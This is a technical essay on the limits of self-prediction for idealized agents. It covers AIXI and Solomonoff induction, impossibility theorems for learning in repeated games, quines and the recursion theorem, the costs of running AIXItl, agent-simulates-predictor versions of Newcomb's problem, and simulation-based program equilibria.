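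Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Sterkenburg explains why enlarging the class in the usual way, by admitting more powerful predictors, still leaves the agent outside it. If the class includes all limit computable predictors, the original prediction argument applies again with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable functions.

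Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, describe the problem in terms of oracles. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based, needs a halting oracle so that it doesn't get stuck when one of its hypotheses runs forever. But a halting oracle only answers questions about machines that don't have one. Fallenstein et al. then consider a weaker oracle that reports what a program will return, and may say anything if the program runs forever. A program can ask this oracle what it will itself return and then return the opposite, so no such oracle can answer correctly about that program.

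The original argument also applies to a real program that approximates AIXI. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using an approximation must eventually stop it and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and another program can counter it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff's priors, and also criticises those priors for depending on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

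### From Putnam to Legg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the prediction argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam showed that no method can meet both requirements, using a more involved proof based on Gödel's.

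A year later, Ray Solomonoff proposed several models of prediction, one of which was a mixture over all computable hypotheses. He noted that this mixture is not computable, so it meets Putnam's first requirement but not the second. Sterkenburg argues that you could as easily call the later version, which uses lower semicomputable hypotheses, unsatisfactory on both counts as the best available compromise, and he concludes that there is no universal prediction method. An agent that somebody intends to run must meet the second requirement. If a program produces its forecasts, its class always leaves out some computable environment.

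In 1985, the statisticians Oakes and Dawid took up a related question about calibration, Oakes in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* and Dawid in his comment on it, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which it forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain. The forecaster cannot be calibrated on the countering sequence, because the next bit is 0 whenever the forecast for a 1 is 50 percent or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. The forecaster could detect the miscalibration from its own record, but any computable correction would give it a new rule with its own countering sequence.

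In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that computable predictors can handle a wide range of sequences, but only if they are highly complex. This is because the countering program consists of the predictor's own program and a few extra lines. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 200, the predictor fails on a sequence that a 10,200-bit program can generate. A predictor that handles every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be almost n bits long. Legg also showed that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors.

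### Nachbar's theorem on learning opponents

An opponent can counter the agent without having its code. In matching pennies, any player who learns to predict the other has a reason to exploit the prediction. Economists have studied this problem in repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly and learn from each other's moves.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed games in which each player has a prior over the other's strategies and always plays a best response to its beliefs. They proved that if each prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to what the other player does, both players learn to predict the course of the game. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

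Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asks whether open-minded priors are enough to secure this. He gives each player a set of "conventional" strategies and looks for beliefs that meet two conditions:

- **Prediction:** whichever conventional strategies the players use, each learns to predict the course of the game.
- **Optimization:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs.

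You could meet both conditions by choosing a set that contains only an equilibrium, but that would assume the answer. Nachbar therefore requires the sets to be *neutral*. They can't depend on the payoffs, and they have to treat the players and the names of the actions alike. If a strategy is in the set, so are its trivial variants, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads. Giving a player more actions can't shrink the set. For every randomized strategy in the set, the set must also include a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomized strategy might take. Any standard limit on complexity gives a neutral set, for example all strategies that a finite program can carry out.

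Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet both conditions for both players if the sets are neutral, the players are impatient enough, and neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative). In many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the result holds however patient the players are.

The proof resembles the action argument. In matching pennies, for any deterministic strategy s of player 1, player 2 has a strategy s′ that beats s in every round. Player 1 then loses 1 each round, though it could break even on average by tossing a coin. If s is a best response to player 1's beliefs, player 1 must be so sure that player 2 won't use s′ that it could never learn to predict s′. But by neutrality, some such s′ is among player 2's conventional strategies, so the prediction condition fails. Randomizing doesn't avoid this, because a randomized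 strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is one too.

Nachbar illustrates this with three conventional strategies: always playing heads, always playing tails, and flipping a fair coin in every round. Each player gives all three a positive probability, so the prediction condition holds. But the natural best response is to watch the other player's first move and act on it, and none of the three strategies does that.

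Suppose both players show heads in the first round. From then on, player 1, who wants to match, always shows heads, and player 2, who wants to differ, always shows tails. After the second round, player 1 has seen heads and then tails, so only the fair coin fits its data. Heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so player 1 has no reason to change. It loses every round from the second on, yet remains certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin.

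Adding more strategies doesn't solve the problem as long as the set remains neutral, because the best response becomes more complicated too. If you include every possible strategy, the best response is in the set, but no prior lets an agent learn to predict all of them. For any forecasting rule, there is a strategy that always takes whichever of two actions the rule assigns the lower probability. This is the same prediction argument, except that the strategy need not be computable.

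Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail. Even when it does fail, the failure may not matter much. In *fictitious play*, a classical learning rule, each player assumes that the other chooses each action with a fixed but unknown probability. In matching pennies, both players come to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin. Typically neither is, but their moves still occur with the frequencies of the Nash equilibrium. In some larger games, though, play follows cycles that an outside analyst can easily see but the players never notice.

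Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003, final version published in 2005) extends the impossibility result to a large class of repeated games, using a more general condition on how varied the strategies must be.

Some classes still contain their own best responses. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. For any prior over these policies, the best response is also in the class. But the class isn't neutral, since it has no policies that start by defecting and later switch to cooperation. And if you add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

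In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is stronger than necessary. For play to approach a Nash equilibrium, players only have to be able to learn *optimal* play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players do better by matching each other's choices. A player in such a game who correctly predicts the other's choice has no reason to counter it.

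### Foster and Young's theorem on uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem restricts the strategies that players take seriously. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, instead make the payoffs uncertain and allow any beliefs and any method of learning from observed actions.

The argument starts with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which both players use all their actions with positive probability in every Nash equilibrium. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's. Both players are perfectly rational and may discount future rewards by any positive amount. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so it can still make occasional bad forecasts.

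If the random amounts are small enough, for almost every draw of the payoffs, there is probability one that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Young explain the idea with a version of matching pennies in which players care only about the current round. The prizes are treats, such as ice cream and crisps, that each player values differently. Suppose player A is certain to play tails. If player B predicts this, B plays heads. But if A predicts that, A should play heads too. Whatever definite choices the players make, at least one of them would switch if both predicted correctly, so at least one has to randomize.

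A rational player randomizes only if it values both actions exactly equally. Suppose B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. Then B randomizes only if

0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat crisps) = 0.127 × u(drink cola) + 0.873 × u(buy milkshake)

where u is the value B places on each outcome. B's forecast depends on the history and its initial beliefs, so there are only finitely many forecasts it could make at this point. The values come from a continuous range, and the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. So neither player randomizes, and at least one of them is making a bad forecast.

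The proof is longer for patient players, because they might use deterministic strategies that respond to each other's past moves. Foster and Young show that such strategies don't let both players forecast well in matching pennies. Either player can expect roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, and the total payoff is close to zero, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one were nearly certain to choose a particular action, the other would foresee it and expect to win. Both would therefore have to randomize for many rounds in a row. As before, a player would do this only if it valued its actions exactly equally, which has probability zero.

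In the published version, Foster and Young state that some forecast is substantially wrong in a positive fraction of all rounds. An outside observer may still see regular frequencies, as in fictitious play, but the players can't use them to predict each other's next moves.

Neither impossibility result rules out a class that contains its own agents. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Nachbar's theorem requires a deterministic counterpart for every randomized strategy, and that Foster and Young's requires payoffs that can take any real value. The class Wyeth and colleagues use meets neither condition.

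## Finding which self-models remain possible

The diagonal arguments rule out certain forecasts of what an agent will do, but people sometimes wrongly conclude that no agent can contain a model of itself. Any program can contain its own full source code, which is one such model.

### Programs that contain their own code

A program that stored its own text in quotation marks would seem to need a second copy inside the first, a third inside the second, and so on. A *quine* avoids this. It is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a page of lecture notes, has an example in Python:

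```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line fills the template's blank, %r, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. When it prints, \n becomes a line break and %% becomes a single percent sign, so the output is the same two lines. One stored copy is enough because the program uses it twice, as the pattern to fill in and as the text for the blank.

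Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a self-printing machine made of two parts, A and B. Part A writes out the text of B. Part B reads that text, computes which program would have written it, and so obtains the text of A. The code of B never refers to A, so the definition isn't circular.

The same method works for a large program. Suppose an agent's working code is a million characters long. If you store a second copy as data and add a short printing routine, the program grows to a little over two million characters, all of which it can reconstruct from the stored copy. It can also reconstruct a single line on request, so it never needs the whole text in memory at once.

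Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. Take any program M that expects two inputs, the text of some program and an ordinary input x. There is then a program Q that, for every x, does what M would do if you gave it Q's own text and x. In the University of Waterloo proof, Q runs three parts in order:

1. A printer writes the text of the other two parts in front of x.
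2. An assembler reads that text, works out the printer that would produce it, and adds the printer's text. The full text of Q now stands in front of x.
3. M runs on the result.

You can write any program as if the language had an instruction for fetching the program's own code. Fenner (2024) points out in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that a machine can refer to itself this way while doing other work.

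### Having the code is not having the output

Notes from the University of Toronto use such an instruction to compute factorials. If the input is 0, the program returns 1. Otherwise it fetches its own code, runs it on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. Given 3, it runs itself on 2, then 1, then 0. The runs on 0, 1, 2 and 3 return 1, 1, 2 and 6. The program stops because the input shrinks by 1 with each call until it reaches 0.

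Now suppose an agent tries to learn its next action by running itself:

1. Fetch your own code.
2. Run it on the current history.
3. Use the result to choose an action.

The copy has the same code and the same history, so it fetches its code and runs another copy, which does the same. No copy ever reaches step 3, so changing step 3 makes no difference. If step 3 is "do what the copy does", heads and tails would both be consistent answers, but the program never produces either.

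You can also see the problem by counting steps. Suppose the agent's whole run takes N steps. If the agent simulates that run exactly, step by step, during the run itself, the simulation takes at least N steps, and the agent still has to read the result and act. The run would then take more than N steps, which contradicts the assumption.

Limiting the number of nested copies ends the regress, but the agent then simulates a program slightly different from itself. Suppose an agent may nest three copies. The innermost plays heads without simulating anything, and each level above it plays the opposite of the copy it runs. The middle copy then plays tails, the outermost copy plays heads, and the agent plays tails. The agent forecast that it would play heads and was wrong, because the copy it ran could nest fewer copies than the agent could. If each level instead repeats the move of the copy it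 runs, every level plays heads and the forecast is right. The regress also ends if each copy decides at random whether to simulate another.

Two agents can produce the same regress together. Wyeth and colleagues describe a player who chooses the best reply by running the other player's program. This works if that program halts, but if both players do it, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1 without end. They compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley would expect him to think.

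### Four kinds of self-model

The diagonal argument doesn't rule out an agent that stores its own description, and some versions of the argument depend on self-description. A program that queries an oracle for its own output, and then returns the opposite, has to give the oracle its own code. In the University of Waterloo notes, a machine of this kind gets its code through the recursion theorem.

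**Predicting one's own action exactly, before choosing.** This depends on how the agent responds to the forecast. With two actions, A and B, there are four possible ways to respond:

| Response to the forecast | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| Always take A | A |
| Always take B | B |
| Do what the forecast says | A and B |
| Do the opposite | None |

The diagonal argument rules out an exact forecast only for an agent that does the opposite of what is forecast. In other cases a correct forecast exists, but the agent has to find it without running itself to the end, which it can often do by reading its own code. If a robot's program begins with an instruction to go to the charger whenever the battery is below 5 percent, the robot can tell what it will do at 3 percent without running the rest of the program.

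An agent that does whatever is predicted has a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which of the consistent predictions to announce, meaning those that would come true once announced. The agent also has some control, since the way it responds to predictions determines which ones are consistent. If it always does the opposite of what is predicted, the predictor must either be inaccurate or withhold its prediction from the agent.

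Reasoning about its own action can also lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10, with access to its own code and its environment's code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

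Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

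An agent can still predict its own action approximately, or from habit. If it has taken the same road on 97 of the last 100 mornings, it can assign a probability of 0.97 to taking it tomorrow without looking at its code. The diagonal argument doesn't forbid this, because the forecast can be wrong. But it does limit how accurately some agents can predict themselves. For example, an agent that always takes whichever action it considers less likely will guess wrong every time. Joint models can include such forecasts, and logical induction is a way to learn them.

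**An environment can predict an agent without reacting against the prediction.** Suppose an agent needs an hour to decide in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor runs the agent's program for an hour beforehand and fills the box accordingly. The predictor doesn't contradict the agent's forecast or punish its choice, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply. If the agent then runs the predictor's program to find out what's in the box, that program runs the agent's, and the regress returns. The agent's hypothesis class may still lack this predictor for another reason, such as the computing power the predictor needs.

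### A class that contains its own best responses

The class from the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains its own best responses without any member simulating another. Wyeth and colleagues take this class from Kalai and Lehrer, and its members are known as *grim-trigger* strategies. The strategy gₜ starts defecting for good in round t, or sooner if the other player defects, and g∞ never defects first.

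The best response stays in the class because a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and each choice corresponds to some gₜ. There is nothing else to decide, since before any defection the only possible history is one in which both players have always cooperated. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 against 0 for a lone defector), and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Both players have cooperated for eight rounds, and the agent is considering three ways to continue. The table gives the total value of each from round 9 on, against three possible opponents:

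| The agent's reply | Against g₁₀ | Against g∞ | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₉: defect from now on | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| g∞: cooperate until the other defects | 11.1 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect once, then cooperate in rounds 10 and 11, and continue only if the other cooperates in round 11 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 29.3 |

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to g₁₀ and 0.2 to g∞. Then replying with g∞ is worth 14.9, g₉ 14 and the third reply 12.3, so the agent should keep cooperating. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, replying with g∞ is worth only 13 and the agent should switch to g₉. Both g∞ and g₉ are in the class.

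Adding tit-for-tat to the class can put the best response outside it, even though tit-for-tat is a very simple strategy. If the agent gives g₁₀ a probability of 0.8 and tit-for-tat 0.2, the third reply is worth 15.7, compared with 14.9 for g∞. Defecting once protects the agent against g₁₀, and the later offer to cooperate restores cooperation if the opponent turns out to be tit-for-tat. No strategy in the enlarged class defects first and later returns to cooperation.

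The grim-trigger class is also limited to a single game whose rules the players already know, as Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that had to learn the payoffs too might need to try moves that no gₜ would make.

### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

In *Embedded World-Models*, part of the web version of their survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment can't model that environment in every detail, because it would have to model itself in every detail too. The self-model would then be as big as the whole agent, but "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

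Critics object that this treats two different problems, size and self-reference, as one. Quines show that size alone doesn't prevent a complete self-description. A part's description can also be as long as the whole's, or longer, because programs that behave identically can differ greatly in length. Suppose an agent's program is a table with a million entries, and a ten-line program would give the same answers. The agent could store an exact model of its world in which the ten-line program replaces the table. The model would be exact even if the agent didn't know that the two programs were equivalent, but the agent would have to work that out to see what its choices bring about.

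The reply depends on the words "in every detail". A quine contains the program, which stays fixed, but not the contents of the agent's memory, which change as it runs. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states, but there are only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits, so at least one state has no shorter description. An exact simulation also needs room for the code that runs it. The step-counting argument shows that the agent wouldn't have enough time either.

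Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might still contain the right model of it. The agent could know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. They add that this isn't knowledge in the usual Bayesian sense, since a Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. To update a hypothesis's weight, the agent needs the probability that the hypothesis gave to what it saw. If it has a predictor's source code but can't compute the predictor's response, it doesn't know how much weight to give the hypothesis containing that predictor. The critics are therefore right that an agent can store a correct model of a world larger than itself, but that doesn't give a Bayesian agent a hypothesis it can use.

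A commenter on *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications* raises a related objection, noting that AIXI-like agents can be embedded in uncomputable worlds. On this view, the difficulty comes from limited resources, not from being part of the world. The disagreement is partly about words, because MIRI describes embedded agents as needing updates that work with limited resources. The distinction still matters to a designer, because more memory and time may relieve a shortage of resources but won't produce a correct forecast for an agent that always does the opposite of what is forecast.

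### Classifying a proposed self-model

1. Does the model need only the agent's code? If so, the recursion theorem supplies it, and you can skip the next three questions.
2. Does the model find the agent's action by running the agent on the same history? If so, it will never return an answer. A limit on time or depth makes it stop, but you then have to check whether the limited copy acts as the full agent does.
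3. Can the forecast affect the action? Write down what the agent would do after each possible forecast. If no forecast comes true, you have to hide the forecast from the agent, let the agent randomize, or accept errors. If several come true, find out what selects among them.
4. Does the forecast have to be exact? If it can be wrong, it may come from past behaviour. In that case, check how it performs in situations the agent hasn't met before.
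5. Is the predictor part of the environment? Determine whether it reacts against its prediction, and whether the agent will try to run the predictor in turn.
6. Is the self-model a member of a class of strategies? Work out the best response to mixtures over the class and see whether it is still a member. Repeat this whenever you add a strategy, even a simple one.

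## Comparing the computing power of agent and predictor

A predictor that never contradicts the agent may still be missing from the agent's class because it takes too long to run. Suppose the class consists of all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per response. A computer can then calculate the mixture, so you can compare the agent's running time with the t steps each hypothesis is allowed.

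### The cost of running every hypothesis

Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, works out this cost. There are on the order of 2^l programs of up to l bits, and running each of them for t steps takes about

2^l × t

steps in every cycle of action and response. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is about a billion steps.

Planning adds to the agent's computation. If there are two actions and two possible responses in each cycle, an agent that looks ten cycles ahead has about a million (4^10) futures to evaluate, so choosing one action takes about 10^15 steps. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, a hypothesis responds in a microsecond, while the agent takes almost 13 days to choose an action.

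Hutter's *AIXItl*, a time-bounded version of AIXI, avoids the planning factor by running candidate policies instead of candidate environments:

1. Before the first action, go through every possible proof up to a set length. Keep the programs that provably never claim more reward than AIXI's mixture expects them to earn.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs for up to t steps each. Every program outputs an action and a claim about its future reward.
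4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim.

Each cycle again takes about 2^l × t steps. The search for proofs happens only once but takes far more steps, about 10^34 if proofs can be up to 100 bits long.

An environment that runs either agent to predict it needs at least a billion steps, and the class allows 1,000. Raising the time limit t to a billion gives the class time to run the old agent, but the new agent, built with the higher limit, takes 10^15 steps. The agent still needs about 2^l times as many steps as the class allows. Length is less of an obstacle, because the size of AIXItl's program grows only with the logarithm of its limits. When l is large, a hypothesis can contain the agent's whole code, but it runs out of time before the code returns an answer.

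On the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, described such an agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

AIXItl judges its policies by AIXI's unlimited mixture, which includes an environment that runs AIXItl, since AIXItl is computable. But each policy has only t steps per cycle to work out what such an environment will do.

Hutter thinks the limited class is large enough for many problems, but names strategic games as a difficult case. In these games, the environment is usually a complex player whose moves are hard to calculate, though this player's abilities may also be limited.

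Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that a real agent is part of its environment and can't have more computing power or memory than that environment provides. A Bayesian agent, however, needs more than any environment it considers. Orseau and Ring therefore define an agent that the environment itself computes, so the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. They also note that once an environment can contain the agent's code, no learning agent can match every other agent in every environment, because for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1.

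### The time hierarchy theorem

Someone might find a faster program that gives the same answers as the agent. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, limits such speedups. Roughly, programs with more time can solve some problems that no program can solve with substantially less.

The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program p as input, runs p on that text for at most T steps, and returns the opposite of p's output. Any program that always finishes within T steps differs from D when given its own text as input. D needs only a little more time than T, to run p and count the steps. So D computes a function that no program can compute within T steps.

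So no 1,000-step program can predict the answers of all billion-step programs. If one could, D could use it to find each answer quickly and then return the opposite. But the theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular agent. For example, an agent that computes for a billion steps and then always goes left is easy to predict.

The prediction argument proves more for an environment that counters the agent's forecasts. If a 20-bit program has a prior weight of 2^−20, the contradiction comes by the 21st bit. The environment needs about a billion steps to calculate each forecast, and no program of up to 20 bits and 1,000 steps can reproduce its output. A slightly longer program might reproduce that output quickly, though, since it can be as simple as a row of zeros.

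Hutter considers whether an agent that runs in time t could be at least as intelligent as every other program with the same time limit. He suspects that such an agent may not exist, because no mixture computable in time t covers everything computable in time t. He instead accepts the factor of 2^l in running time, and expects it to be very difficult to remove without losing generality.

### Predictors that fit in the class

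A predictor can get by with little computation if the agent's behavior has a simple regularity. Take an AIXI-style agent that considers "box full" and "box empty" in Newcomb's problem. The agent may compute for a billion steps before each decision, but it takes both boxes whatever probabilities it gives these two hypotheses. A predictor designed around this fact can leave the box empty without running anything. The program "always empty" is in the agent's hypothesis class, and the agent keeps taking both boxes after learning it.

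Other regularities disappear once the agent learns about them. Suppose an agent always buys fuel at whichever of two stations posts the lower price. The company that owns both can predict the agent's choice with one comparison of the posted prices, and it adds 5 cents a litre at the pump of the station it expects the agent to use. The agent has a hypothesis for this rule, so it eventually learns about the surcharge. It then goes to the station with the higher posted price whenever the difference is less than 5 cents, and the company's prediction is wrong on those days.

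A predictor can be approximate. For example, it could run the first 1,000 steps of the agent's search and predict that the agent will take the best action found by then. The class contains this predictor if its code fits within l, even if it is right only 90 percent of the time.

The diagonal argument still holds in a weaker form under approximation. Suppose a deterministic environment in the class has prior weight w and sometimes emits the bit that the mixture considers less likely. By the bound on wrong forecasts, this can happen at most log₂(1/w) times. If w = 2^−20, the limit is 20, and an environment that did so in one round out of ten would pass it by round 210, so it can't be in the class. A predictor that needs little compute can be in the class and counter the agent for a while, but it must stop succeeding as the agent learns its program.

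Random errors delay the contradiction. If the environment emits the less likely bit with probability 0.6 in every round, the log loss of its own probabilities is lower than the mixture's by at least 0.029 bits per round on average. For a hypothesis with weight 2^−20, the total difference can't exceed 20 bits, so the contradiction comes within about 690 rounds instead of 21. There is no contradiction if the probability is 0.5, because the environment is then a fair coin.

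The action argument has the same threshold. Suppose a predictor forecasts the agent's action correctly with probability 0.7 and puts a reward of 1 on the other action. If a deterministic agent is sure of this, it values the action it is about to take at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, so it still can't take the action it values more. When the predictor's accuracy is 0.5, both actions have the same value.

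The agent can have more computing power than its opponent. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent is a deterministic 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps to choose each move. After at most 20 wrong forecasts, the agent wins every round. To counter the agent, the opponent would need about a billion steps.

### When the agent can run the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, having more computing power than the predictor can make the agent worse off. Gary Drescher described this case, now known as *agent simulates predictor*, and Vladimir Slepnev posted a formal version in 2011. The predictor can't run the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can run the predictor in full.

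The agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box. It now treats the prediction as settled, so it takes both boxes, which pays 1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might have reasoned that the prediction would match its choice, taken only the opaque box, and received 1,000,000.

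The agent fails even though its class contains the predictor and its forecasts of the contents are perfect. Realizability guarantees good forecasts, but the agent loses here because of how it uses them.

The Alignment Forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes two cases in which agents act on proofs. Each agent looks for a proof that some action pays 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

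In the successful case, the predictor can search every proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent has less time, since it considers only proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic sound. The agent has no time to repeat the predictor's search, but it finds a short proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. This implies that one-boxing pays 1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes and the predictor fills the box.

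The other case swaps the two methods. The agent now has time to retrace the predictor's whole search. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays 1,001,000. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove is that two-boxing pays 1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor has the stronger axioms, so it can prove in advance that the agent will two-box, and it leaves the box empty.

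A commenter on the post objects that the losing agent may be right to two-box because it can't prove that its predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and does not prove that it would pay 1,000,000.

### Proposed answers and what they cost

Most proposals keep the agent from treating the prediction as settled before it chooses. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects posts on the problem, including Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. In Demski's approach, the agent reasons only a little before choosing a policy, which specifies what it will do for each result its later computations might produce. If the agent adopts "one-box whatever the simulation shows", a competent predictor fills the box.

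This requires choosing when to stop and commit to a policy. The agent may know too little to choose a good policy if it commits too early, but by waiting too long it may work out the prediction first. It must also follow the policy when the predictor makes a mistake. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, always one-boxing still earns far more on average than always two-boxing, but one time in ten the agent knows that the box is empty and takes only that box anyway.

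Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly instead of running the predictor. The agent would spend a small part of its computing budget looking for a proof that one-boxing leads to the million, and act as soon as it found one. The predictor may be able to follow this short search. But the approach works only if a short proof exists, and the agent gives up whatever it might have learned by thinking longer.

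You could also give the agent axioms strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so that the agent can trust it, as in the successful case above. This is less useful when the predictor is a person or a trained system, because these don't work from a known list of axioms.

The last option is to accept the loss, on the grounds that the contents are known and two-boxing pays more. This means accepting that an agent can end up with 999,000 less because it has more computing power. Another post in the collection discusses whether the problem is "fair".

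Slepnev also devised a game, described in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, in which a weaker player takes advantage of a stronger one. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid its own number, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows about the simulation writes 9, because the agent will discover the 9 and its best reply is 1. If the agent instead commits to writing 5 whatever the human does, a human who foresees the commitment also does best with 5. But if the human writes 9 anyway, both get nothing.

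### Simulations that end by chance

When two programs simulate each other, neither can finish first, however much computing power they have. The simulation can still end if each program sometimes acts without simulating the other.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other players' code and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium in such a game. His program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. The equilibrium is fragile because two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code will defect against each other.

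Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what the other program does:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

If both players submit this program, each run has probability e of ending the chain. The expected length, counting the outermost run, is 1/e, or 20 runs when e = 0.05. Half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about 1 in 100 goes beyond 90. The innermost program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

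With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with each level of simulation serving as a round. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and the programs keep properties of the original strategies.

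Random stopping ends the simulation with probability 1 but sets no fixed limit on its length. Another post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, mentions long running times as a weakness. Suppose each run takes 40 steps and an agent's class allows 1,000. That allows 25 runs, and about 28 percent of the chains are longer. Cutting off no more than 1 chain in 1,000 requires allowing 135 runs, or 5,400 steps. When the two programs always cooperate, though, the hypothesis "the other program cooperates" predicts the result just as well with almost no computation.

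Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with programs that work differently. His *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers an opponent that cooperates if it can prove that the other player will. The two programs cooperate, and this is also an equilibrium. One weakness of Oesterheld's program is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

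### Three or more programs

The method fails with three players if each program has to run both of the others. With e = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth level has about 600 runs on average. Only 1 simulation in 19 would end. The simulation is certain to end only if e is at least 1/2.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e, and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position 0, it acts immediately. At any later position, it simulates all the programs at each earlier position, by passing them the sequence with some initial numbers removed, and responds to their moves. The positions get smaller with each nested simulation, so the process must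 end.

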